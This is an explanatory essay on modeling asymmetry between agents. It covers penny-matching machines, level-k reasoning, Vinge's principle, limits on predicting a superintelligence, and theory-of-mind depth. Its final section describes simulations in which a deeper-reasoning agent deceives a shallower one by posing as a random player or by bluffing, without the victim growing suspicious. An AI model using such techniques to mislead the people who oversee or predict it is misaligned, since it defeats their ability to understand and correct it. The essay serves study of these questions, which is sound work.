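# When One Agent Can Model Another Far Better Than the Reverse

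## What does it mean for one agent to model another better?

A modeling asymmetry occurs when one agent predicts another much more accurately than the other predicts it. In an early example from the 1950s, the mathematician Claude Shannon built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against his colleagues. In this game, each player secretly picks heads or tails, and then both show their coins. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Shannon's machine won when the coins matched, so it had to guess what the person would pick.

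*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine did so. The machine, which usually beat people, sorted play into eight situations. These depended on whether the person had won or lost the round before last, whether they had then repeated or switched sides, and whether they had won or lost the latest round. For each situation, the machine remembered what the person had done the last two times. If they had done the same thing both times, such as switching sides, it bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

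An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A model of an agent is whatever another agent uses to predict its choices. It can be as simple as Shannon's two remembered moves per situation or a rule of thumb like "people open with rock", or as detailed as a full simulation of the other agent. Models can also cover the goals, plans and beliefs behind the choices, and the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) includes methods for inferring them. The better modeler is the agent that can model the other far better than the other can model it.

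"Better" here refers only to prediction. Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953) estimated that the brain has about ten billion neurons, roughly a million times as many elements as the largest computers of the time. The penny-matching machine was far smaller than those computers, and its opponents could do many things it could not. Chess engines such as Stockfish, by contrast, defeat the best grandmasters, but Skidanov (2025) points out in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* that they have trouble predicting the moves of ordinary players. Engines search for the best move, which amateurs often don't play.

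### Matching pennies, with numbers

If the players bet a dollar on each round, a player who guesses the other's coin correctly with probability q wins an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars per round. At q = 0.7, that is 40 cents.

Seventy percent is a realistic figure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once wrote a simple program that predicted whether a person would type "f" or "d" next, based on the keys they had already typed. He recalls in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* that it is easy to be right about 70% of the time, because most people don't know how to type randomly and alternate too much.

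An agent's best response is the action that pays it most, given what it expects the other agent to do. For example, if the matcher expects heads, its best response is heads. To exploit an opponent is to use a prediction of its behavior to earn more at its expense, as a matcher does after noticing that its opponent alternates too often. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because one player wins exactly what the other loses.

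Now suppose the other player stops choosing and flips a fair coin. Any guess then has a 50% chance of being right, so q is 0.5 and 2q − 1 is zero. More data or a faster computer doesn't help, because a modeling advantage requires the other player to be at least partly predictable. One student, who said he "just used his free will," did hold Aaronson's program to exactly 50%.

An agent's guaranteed value, or maximin, is the most it can secure on average whatever the other agent does, even if the other knows its strategy. In matching pennies, suppose a player shows heads with probability p, independently each round, and the opponent knows p. The opponent guesses the likelier side, and the player loses |2p − 1| per round on average. This loss is smallest at p = ½, where it is zero, so the player's guaranteed value is zero and flipping a fair coin secures it. John von Neumann proved more generally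 in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, each side has a strategy, often a randomized one, that secures what it would get if both sides played perfectly.

The protection holds, though, only if the opponent cannot foresee the flip itself. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Learning those probabilities is "entirely unhelpful" to an opponent, but an opponent who can predict each draw wins every game.

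The player must also actually randomize, and knowing that it should is not enough. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six language models a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes and read a random sample of their reasoning. In all 48 sampled replies from three of the models, the model computed the correct mixture and then argued for one definite choice, in one case with the words "But since I have to pick one." In a separate task, Foster told the models to pick each of two letters half the time and showed them their own earlier picks. Five of the six picked the letters about equally often, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, which made their picks predictable. An opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least 80% of the time, which in matching pennies is worth at least 0.6 a round.

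A player who always randomizes is safe but never exploits anybody. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) describes a rock-paper-scissors programming competition with matches of 1,000 games. The programs that randomized evenly broke even against every opponent and finished in the middle of the rankings. The winner, Iocaine Powder, accounted for opponents that played at random, opponents that were learning its patterns, and opponents that had prepared a counter to its own learning.

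### Four sources of the advantage

One agent can model another better because it has more data about the other, has more computation, reasons more deeply about the other's reasoning, or has access to the other's inner workings. These advantages often occur together, but an agent can be ahead in one and behind in the others.

Data about another agent's past behavior go stale. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) explains that a model fitted to a learning opponent's past always lags behind it, and proposes predicting how the opponent will adapt. An agent with a short record and a good account of how its opponent learns may therefore predict better than one with a long record. Data about one person also have to be plentiful before they predict that person better than data about people in general. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2022) adjusted Maia, a program that predicts human chess moves,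 to individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-like play, this added four to five percentage points of accuracy but took at least 5,000 games per player. With around 1,000 games, the unadjusted program often predicted better.

More computation does not guarantee better predictions of an opponent. At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger had also built a penny-matching machine, hoping for a computer that could adjust to changing circumstances. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) suggests that such a computer might be especially valuable to the telephone industry. Shannon's machine used about half as many relays, but it won about 55–45 when the engineers connected the two for several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, and Shannon's design won all ten matches of 200 rounds, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average. It probably adapted faster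 because it looked only at the last two occasions, whereas Hagelbarger's kept a running count for each situation and took longer to register a changed habit. A third program, which searched the whole history for the longest repeated pattern, beat them both, so more computation is not a handicap in itself.

Depth can be defined by level-k reasoning: a level-0 player does not model others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level 0 always plays rock, level 1 plays paper and level 2 plays scissors. An agent can have other modeling advantages without having more depth. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people at rock-paper-scissors. The models played 300-round games against 15 bots that had already played 411 people. Gemini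 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the bots with fixed habits more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the habits sooner. To explain this, the researchers searched for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The program that best fitted the humans tracked how often the opponent made each move, while the programs for the three stronger models also tracked which moves the opponent tended to play after particular earlier moves. Yet all of these programs were level 1 and made no allowance for an opponent that was modeling them back, and both people and models generally did worse against bots that adapted to them. A player that tracks its opponent's moves well but reasons only at level 1 can be deceived by an opponent who knows which patterns it is looking for.

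Access means being able to inspect the mechanism that produces the other's choices, as developers can with an AI system. Aaronson had full access to the key-press program, since he had written it and knew exactly how it worked, but he still could not beat it. In principle he could have worked out its next prediction and pressed the other key, but a person can hardly do that much bookkeeping in their head while typing. The program needed no information about him beyond his recent key presses.

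### When both sides can gain

In a mixed-motive game, the sides share some interests and conflict on others. The guaranteed value is much less reassuring in these games, as a trust game from Kovařík and colleagues shows. Alice can lend Bob $100,000 for an investment that will earn $40,000. If she declines, neither gains anything. If she lends him the money, he can either cooperate, in which case each gains $20,000, or keep her money.

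Suppose Alice trusts with probability t and Bob always keeps the money. She loses $100,000 × t on average, so only t = 0 avoids a loss, and her guaranteed value is zero, the payoff from no deal. Randomizing cannot guarantee her the $20,000 gain, because she gets it only if Bob decides to share. Haggling over a price has the same structure. If a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100 (their reservation prices), they have $40 to divide, but either can refuse every offer, so neither has a strategy that guarantees any of it. In a zero-sum game, whatever is worst for you is best for your opponent, but in a mixed-motive game he can hurt you by wrecking the deal for both of you, and no strategy guarantees you a fair share.

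Knowing the other side's strategy may not help either. Suppose Bob acts through a robot, and Alice learns exactly how likely the robot is to cooperate. Bob knows this and sets the probability at 5/6. Trusting then has an expected value of 20,000 × 5/6 − 100,000 × 1/6 = 0 for Alice, just enough for her not to refuse, while Bob averages about $33,000. If the information costs Alice anything, she loses money on average, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

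Foresight can even do harm to the agent that has it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove that the ability to simulate the other player benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, and then give a game in which it benefits only the player under simulation. The simulator picks up or down, and the other player picks left or right, with these payoffs:

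| | Other picks left | Other picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator picks up** | simulator 0, other 3 | simulator 1, other 2 |
| **Simulator picks down** | simulator 2, other 1 | simulator 0, other 0 |

If the simulator can't foresee the other player's choice, the other player picks left, which gives it a higher payoff whichever move the simulator makes. The simulator responds with down and gets 2. If the simulator is sure to see the choice in advance, and the other player knows this, the other player picks right instead. The simulator's best response is then up, which gives it only 1, so perfect prediction halves its payoff.

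*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) mentions earlier results in which an agent sometimes did better because its model of its opponent was incorrect. The error made the agent play contrary to what the opponent's correct model predicted.

### Measuring the asymmetry

The direct measure is how often A correctly predicts B's choice and how often B correctly predicts A's. In matching pennies, if both players act on their predictions, each wins exactly when its prediction is right. One player wins each round, so the two accuracies add up to one. If the accuracies are 70% and 30%, the gap is 0.4, which is also the better predictor's average payoff per round.

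Most games are less convenient, and researchers usually measure only one direction. In chess the standard measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a program correctly predicts the human's move. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the current best predictor, Maia-3, uses this measure on 884,049 positions. It doesn't measure how well those humans could have predicted Maia-3. Wang and colleagues include a table showing that programs discovered from human play predict language models poorly, and vice versa. This shows that people and models play differently, but the programs are the researchers' descriptions of the players, so the table doesn't measure how well people and models would predict each other.

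The second measure is how much payoff a model loses to its opponent. Foster estimated it by randomly splitting each model's replies in half, finding the opponent's best fixed choice on one half, and scoring that choice on the other, so that chance patterns would not be mistaken for real weaknesses. Even when the models could use a random-number tool, such an opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most of their decisions, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates show what an informed opponent could gain, but Foster leaves open whether actual opponents would learn to do so.

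When the agents are partners, the corresponding measure is how much they lose when the model is wrong. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues report a test of this kind using the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They compared an agent's score when it kept the same partner throughout with its score when they swapped the partner halfway. A large drop suggests that the agent had been relying on a model of the first partner. Across five training methods, larger drops tended to go with better cooperation with unfamiliar partners (a rank correlation of 0.7), though five data points is a small sample.

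## Can an agent predict one more capable than itself?

Shannon's penny-matching machine could predict people far more capable than itself, so an agent can at least sometimes predict a more capable one. It can't always do so, according to Vinge's principle, an argument named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to think of everything a character thinks of, which makes it hard to write a character much cleverer than the author.

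### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose you can predict, in any position, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Then you can play chess by asking yourself on every turn what Deep Blue would do, and doing that.
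3. You would make the same moves as Deep Blue, so you would be as good at chess as Deep Blue.
4. You are not that good, so there must be positions in which you cannot predict its move.

A player much weaker than a champion cannot predict every one of the champion's moves but may still predict most of them. Someone who guesses each move with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance of guessing 40 in a row correctly (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015), and a single bad move can lose a game.

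You can also be confident of the result without knowing which moves will lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for either player, the one that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win if the game starts even. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive there.

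This state of mind is known as Vingean uncertainty, and Arbital illustrates its oddness with a thought experiment. On each turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, such as 5% to each of 20 moves if you have no idea which it will choose. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized and your prospects have got worse, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

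One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter seems to be right. The confidence comes from knowing a system's goal and that it is competent enough to reach it, which doesn't require it to be smarter than you. The prediction can fail if you are wrong about either. If the friend driving you to the airport doesn't know the roads, or secretly wants you to miss the flight, you may not arrive.

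### Testing Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

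At most, the proof shows that a person can't predict every decision of a smarter system early enough to use the predictions. The contradiction only arises if the person can predict all of the decisions, or at least all those that make the system smarter, so some decisions may still be predictable. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that better-than-random prediction remains possible. The published version of *Unpredictability of AI* is subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. The person also has to make the predictions in time, because someone who needs a year to work out what the system will do in the next minute can't use the answer to act as the system does.

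An agent can also predict a more capable one at tasks too simple for greater capability to help. Many people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a superintelligence can't improve on perfect play, so they can predict its moves except where several are equally good. Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed domains like this one, but its *Advanced agent properties* adds that beating an actual person at tic-tac-toe is a richer problem, because the person might be open to distraction or bribery.

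People can also predict with a machine's help. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running the copy, provided that the copy is fast enough and, if the program randomizes, draws the same random numbers. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because the person and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue. But the person alone doesn't, so Yampolskiy's inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent fails if the predictor may use a machine. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. That theorem concerns all programs taken together, whatever their capability, so it gives no reason to think that more capable programs are harder to predict.

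A record of an agent's past behavior can substitute for a copy of the agent if the same situation comes up again. Predicting its behavior in new situations is harder. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can infer about that behavior from a complete record. They assume that the agent does what it believes is best and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it.

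In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the system might have learned. Their equations imply these chances of a good outcome:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
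|---|---|---|
| **Original patients, either model** | 40% | 60% |
| **Patients on the second drug, first model** | 20% | 80% |
| **Patients on the second drug, second model** | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the record perfectly, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system would prefer for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the record rules out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. Here it rules out neither treatment. An observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if the new condition was already common in the record. Even an observer far more capable than the system couldn't rule out either treatment for certain from the same record.

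A more capable agent can be easier to predict than a weaker one. Stockfish has trouble predicting amateurs, whose mistakes are hard to foresee, and people can find more capable language models easier to predict than weaker ones. If you know the right answer to a question, an agent that reliably gets it right is easier to predict than one that often gets it wrong. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the other agent. This doesn't fit the evidence above well, but it is more plausible for problems that the predictor can't solve.

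A predictor may recognize a solution without being able to find it. Suppose a strong player sees a forced checkmate in four moves. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, possible sequences of that length. A weak player is unlikely to predict the right one unaided, but can often follow it once somebody points it out, and so could pick it out of a short list. In other cases the predictor can't recognize the solution either. Arbital's example is somebody in the 11th century who looks at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner without knowing the principles that make it work.

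### How complex does a predictor have to be?

Vinge's principle compares two agents' skill at a task, while Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) compares their complexity. In Legg's setting, a program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity because "print 01 forever" is a short program. If a sequence starts with the results of a million coin flips, its complexity is almost certainly about a million, because the program has to contain the results. (Switching programming languages changes the length by at most a constant.) A predictor is a program, so it has a complexity too.

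Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes and is right from then on. Writing K(p) for the complexity of a predictor p, Legg's theorem is that if p can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. In words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of roughly n. Legg also shows how to build a predictor that is only slightly more complex than this, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of n, so the bound is close to exact.

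The proof uses a diagonal argument to show that every predictor fails on some sequence. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…, and every guess is wrong. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below n. Randomizing the guesses doesn't help, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print whichever digit it is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

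A simple agent can sometimes predict a complex one. Legg points out that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about everything after the flips. The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but predicting a particular agent only requires learning that agent's behavior.

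Another of Legg's results makes the theorem less relevant to actual agents, which are limited by computing time rather than by the complexity of the predictor. One fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. The only sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute. But after seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total when n = 50.

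*Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) applies this result to a game between a predictor and an evader. A predictor with enough more computing time than the evader can learn to predict every possible evader limited to that time. The same advantage lets an evader learn to evade every such predictor, so Hibbard calls the game a computational resources arms race. His software experiments suggest that this also holds for agents with modest resources. However, a bigger machine can still lose, as Hagelbarger's did to Shannon's.

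The idea of defeating a predictor by working out its prediction and doing the opposite is older than these results. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces it to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used it to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson refuted him with an argument that relies implicitly on the halting problem. A player can't assume that its simulation of the other will ever finish, particularly if the other is simulating it back.

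Brand and Dowe study repeated matching pennies between two programs. If both programs must always finish, neither player has an inherent advantage. Once one player has fixed how it picks its program, even if it picks at random, the other can win almost every round by working through a long enough list of candidate programs and moving to the next after each error. If the players can also use programs that sometimes run forever, and a missing answer counts as a 0, the player who tries to match has a winning strategy.

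### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Two players can also fail to predict each other even if both are perfectly rational. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start with a version of matching pennies in which the prizes are snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

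Suppose A is confident that B will show tails. A wants to match, so A also shows tails. If B is a good predictor, B expects this and shows heads, so A was wrong. Two good predictors therefore can't both make a definite choice, and at least one of them has to randomize. But a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, the values u that B puts on the four outcomes would have to satisfy

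0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that this holds exactly is zero. It remains zero over the whole game, because B could have made only finitely many forecasts by any given day. So each day, at least one player is predicting badly.

This argument works for players who care only about today's snack. Foster and Young prove that players who plan ahead can't escape the problem either. Their theorem assumes that:

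- both players are perfectly rational, and discount future payoffs at least a little;
- the game is a small perturbation of a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions;
- chance draws the perturbations once, from a continuous distribution that both players know, and each player sees only their own payoffs; and
- the players learn only from each other's actions.

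Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules and initial beliefs they have. A player learns to predict if the average squared error between its forecasts and the opponent's actual choice probabilities goes to zero. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* describes the forecasts as substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

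The theorem doesn't rule out a modeling asymmetry, because only one of the players has to fail. It also doesn't cover a player who can inspect how the other makes decisions, or opponents who aren't perfectly rational, such as the people who played against Shannon's machine.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had earlier proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. For instance, if each player believes the other is flipping a coin with some unknown fixed bias, each will respond with definite choices that change over time, a strategy that neither considered possible.

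An outside observer may find the same players' average behavior easier to predict. In matching pennies, if each player best-responds to how often the other has chosen heads so far, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium frequencies, even though they keep mispredicting each other.

### What remains predictable

If you know what a capable agent wants, you can often predict roughly what it will bring about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that this would hold even for a superintelligence. Its values would determine what it does with the world, and people may be able to influence those values because they will build it. If several superintelligences competed, Bostrom expects that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior.

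You can predict some things without knowing an agent's goal. In an example from Arbital, you find a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. You could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, because efficient power is useful for many goals.

Relying on an agent's goals in this way raises a problem for an agent that designs its own successor. The designer should be able to trust the successor to pursue the designer's goals without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why it is hard to formalize. Standard theories assume that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know, so an agent that knows its future self will act rationally already knows what its future self will do. Researchers have only limited models without this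 assumption. An agent can also trust its future self without good reason. In the procrastination paradox, an agent puts off a task forever because it trusts its future self to do it later.

An agent can also predict some things a more capable agent won't do if it knows the rules that constrain it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. The laws of physics and chemistry also set limits, so even a superintelligence presumably can't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such predictions depend on how well the predictor knows the rules. People in the 10th century would have been bad at predicting the limits of 20th-century technology, and nobody today knows all the rules of human psychology.

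A capable agent is also limited by what it has been able to learn. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in simple environments the agent can fully observe, an agent able to handle a wide range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Scarce data and unpredictable real-world systems therefore limit how well any agent, however capable, can generalize.

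## How does a deeper reasoner exploit a shallower one?

A player who reasons more steps ahead can work through a shallower player's thinking and choose the best response to it, but only if they know where that thinking stops. In the guessing game, for example, many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize.

Level-0 players don't think about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to say 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k increases.

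Zero is also the answer that perfectly rational players would give if they all knew that the others were perfectly rational. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so none of them would guess higher than that. But then two thirds of the average can't be more than 44, and so on down to 0.

Suppose ten people play. Eight guess 33, one guesses 22 and one guesses 0. The average is 28.6, and two thirds of that is 19.1. The player who guessed 22 wins, missing by 2.9. The eight who guessed 33 miss by 13.9, and the player who guessed 0, the "rational" answer, misses by 19.1 and comes last. A guess of 15 instead of 0 would also have lost to 22.

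In the guessing game, the equilibrium guess of 0 doesn't protect the player who makes it the way a fair coin does in matching pennies. Zero does badly against any large crowd that agrees on another number. If everyone else guesses x, the target is about 2x/3, which is twice as far from 0 as from x. With only two players, though, 0 can't lose, because the lower guess always wins.

Reasoning too deeply can hurt a player even more in rock-paper-scissors. If level 0 always plays the same move, a player one level above its opponent wins every round, a player two levels above loses every round, and a player three levels above ties because it plays the same move as its opponent. Deeper reasoning helps only if the player correctly judges how deeply its opponent reasons, and this also applies to a person playing against an AI.

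People who know more may find this judgment especially hard. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) found that better-informed people systematically fail to work out what less-informed people would think, although economists usually assume they can. Participants couldn't ignore what they knew, even when it was in their interest to do so. Market forces reduced this "curse" by about half. The experiments were about information, not depth of reasoning, but somebody who has worked out the argument for 0 could easily make a similar mistake and overestimate how many others have too.

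### How much each extra step adds

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much deeper reasoning helps by having programs of different depths play each other at four zero-sum games. They measure depth in orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A zero-order program expects its opponent to keep playing as it has before and best-responds to that, so it is roughly a level-1 player. A first-order program considers that its opponent may be reasoning this way, so it is roughly level 2, and so on.

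The programs start with no information about each other's depth. Each one can use every order up to its maximum and gains confidence in an order when that order correctly predicts the opponent's move. Programs also differ in learning speed, which is how much weight they give to the latest round.

In rock-paper-scissors, first-order programs beat zero-order ones unless they learned extremely slowly. When both learned fast, the first-order program won almost every round, because a fast-learning zero-order program confidently predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move, which makes its own next move easy to predict. Second-order programs beat first-order ones by slightly less. Third-order programs had only a small edge over second-order ones, and when fourth-order programs played third-order ones, the faster learner usually won.

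The gains also faded after the second order in a version with five moves, so having too little to think about with only three moves may not be the only reason. The same happened in Limited Bidding, a game of five rounds in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, can play each token only once, and wins a round by playing the higher token. Fourth-order programs had no advantage in that game.

De Weerd and colleagues attribute the fading gains to how the shallower program reacts when its predictions fail. When a third-order program meets a second-order one, both start with zero-order play and move up as their predictions succeed. Once the deeper program reaches second-order play, its opponent can no longer predict it, loses confidence in all its predictions and falls back to zero-order play. The deeper program switches to first-order play to take advantage, but the opponent can recognize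 that, so it regains confidence and moves up again. The opponent changes strategy so often that the deeper program has difficulty modeling it.

Deeper reasoning also helped less in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where two different moves beat each move. A program that expects a particular move then often has two equally good replies, so its opponent can't tell which it will choose. A shallower player might therefore protect itself by not always playing the move it thinks is best, though that gives up some of what it could win. Extra experiments suggested that in simple games like rock-paper-scissors, a program benefits more from remembering what its opponent did than from reasoning about what the opponent thinks.

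Reasoning about others is more useful when past experience is a poor guide. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, two programs compete to trade with a third. All three need chips of particular colors to move across a board towards their goals. Each competitor makes one offer, and the third program accepts the better one, or neither if both would leave it worse off.

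When every game used the same board and goals, a zero-order program facing a zero-order competitor gained about 15 points from trading, and a first-order program gained 16.8. When every game used a new board, the zero-order program gained nothing and the first-order program gained 22. The zero-order program learns which offers succeed on each board, but with about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible boards, it almost never sees the same one twice. The first-order program considers what the others need, so it can make a sensible offer on a board it has never seen. Second- and third-order reasoning helped further in both settings, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing.

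However, the competitors didn't benefit when both reasoned more deeply. On the unchanging board, when both went from zero-order to second-order reasoning, each one's gain fell slightly, from about 15 points to 14.4. The third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1, because each competitor foresaw the other's offer and made a more generous one.

### Passing as a random player

The programs above gain by predicting their opponents' moves. A deeper player can also choose its own moves so that a shallower one draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if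 it refuses, neither gets anything for that round.

The receiver can imagine only two kinds of sender:

- A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, whatever the receiver does.
- A threshold sender starts by offering close to nothing and offers more only after a refusal. It won't go beyond the point where its own share falls to a fixed minimum, which is 0.1 for some threshold senders and 0.5 for others.

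The receiver works out from the offers which kind of sender it is facing and plays the best response. The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's low offers until the sender won't go any higher. Refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets. In level-k terms, both kinds of sender are level 0 and the receiver is level 1.

The deceiver is a level-2 sender. Like a threshold sender, it has a minimum of 0.1 or 0.5, but it can also simulate the receiver's reasoning. It sees that the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it believes is random. So the deceiver opens with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the deceiver then cuts its offers sharply.

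The receiver doesn't become suspicious, because it has no reason to expect a random sender's offers to stay high. A random sender makes each offer with probability 1/11, so a long run of tiny offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver therefore believes throughout the game that the sender is most likely random. The deceiver gives up some money in the first round and more than makes up for it in later rounds.

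When the deceiver's minimum was 0.1, it kept an average of 40% more than the receiver expected. When its minimum was 0.5, it kept an average of 70% more. For example, if the receiver expected the sender to keep half of each unit, 40% more would be 0.70 and 70% more would be 0.85. The percentages compare the deceiver's actual earnings with the receiver's mistaken forecast, not with the receiver's earnings or with what an honest sender would have earned.

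Alon and colleagues argue that a shallower agent can't, in general, correctly infer a deeper agent's intentions, because it would have to model its own reasoning from the outside. The simulation builds in this limitation by leaving "a sender pretending to be random" out of the receiver's hypotheses, so no sequence of offers could lead the receiver to that conclusion. The deceptive sender also knows exactly how the receiver makes decisions, including how often it randomly picks an inferior option. A human swindler wouldn't know a target this well, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to people.

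A second simulation shows that a deceiver can also misjudge its victim's depth. In this zero-sum game, one of two payoff tables applies for 12 rounds, and only the row player can know which. In each table, the column player loses 4 in one column and nothing in another, and these two columns are swapped between the tables. In the third column, the column player gains or loses 2, depending on the row.

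A straightforward row player who knows the table chooses the row that would win 2 in the third column. A level-1 column player can infer from this choice which table applies, and so which column to pick to lose nothing. A level-2 row player bluffs by choosing the other row, so the level-1 column player infers the wrong table and picks the column where it loses 4. But a level-3 column player recognizes the bluff, picks the third column and takes 2 from the bluffer in every round. The bluffer believes it is facing a level-1 player, so it dismisses these unexpected choices as random slips.

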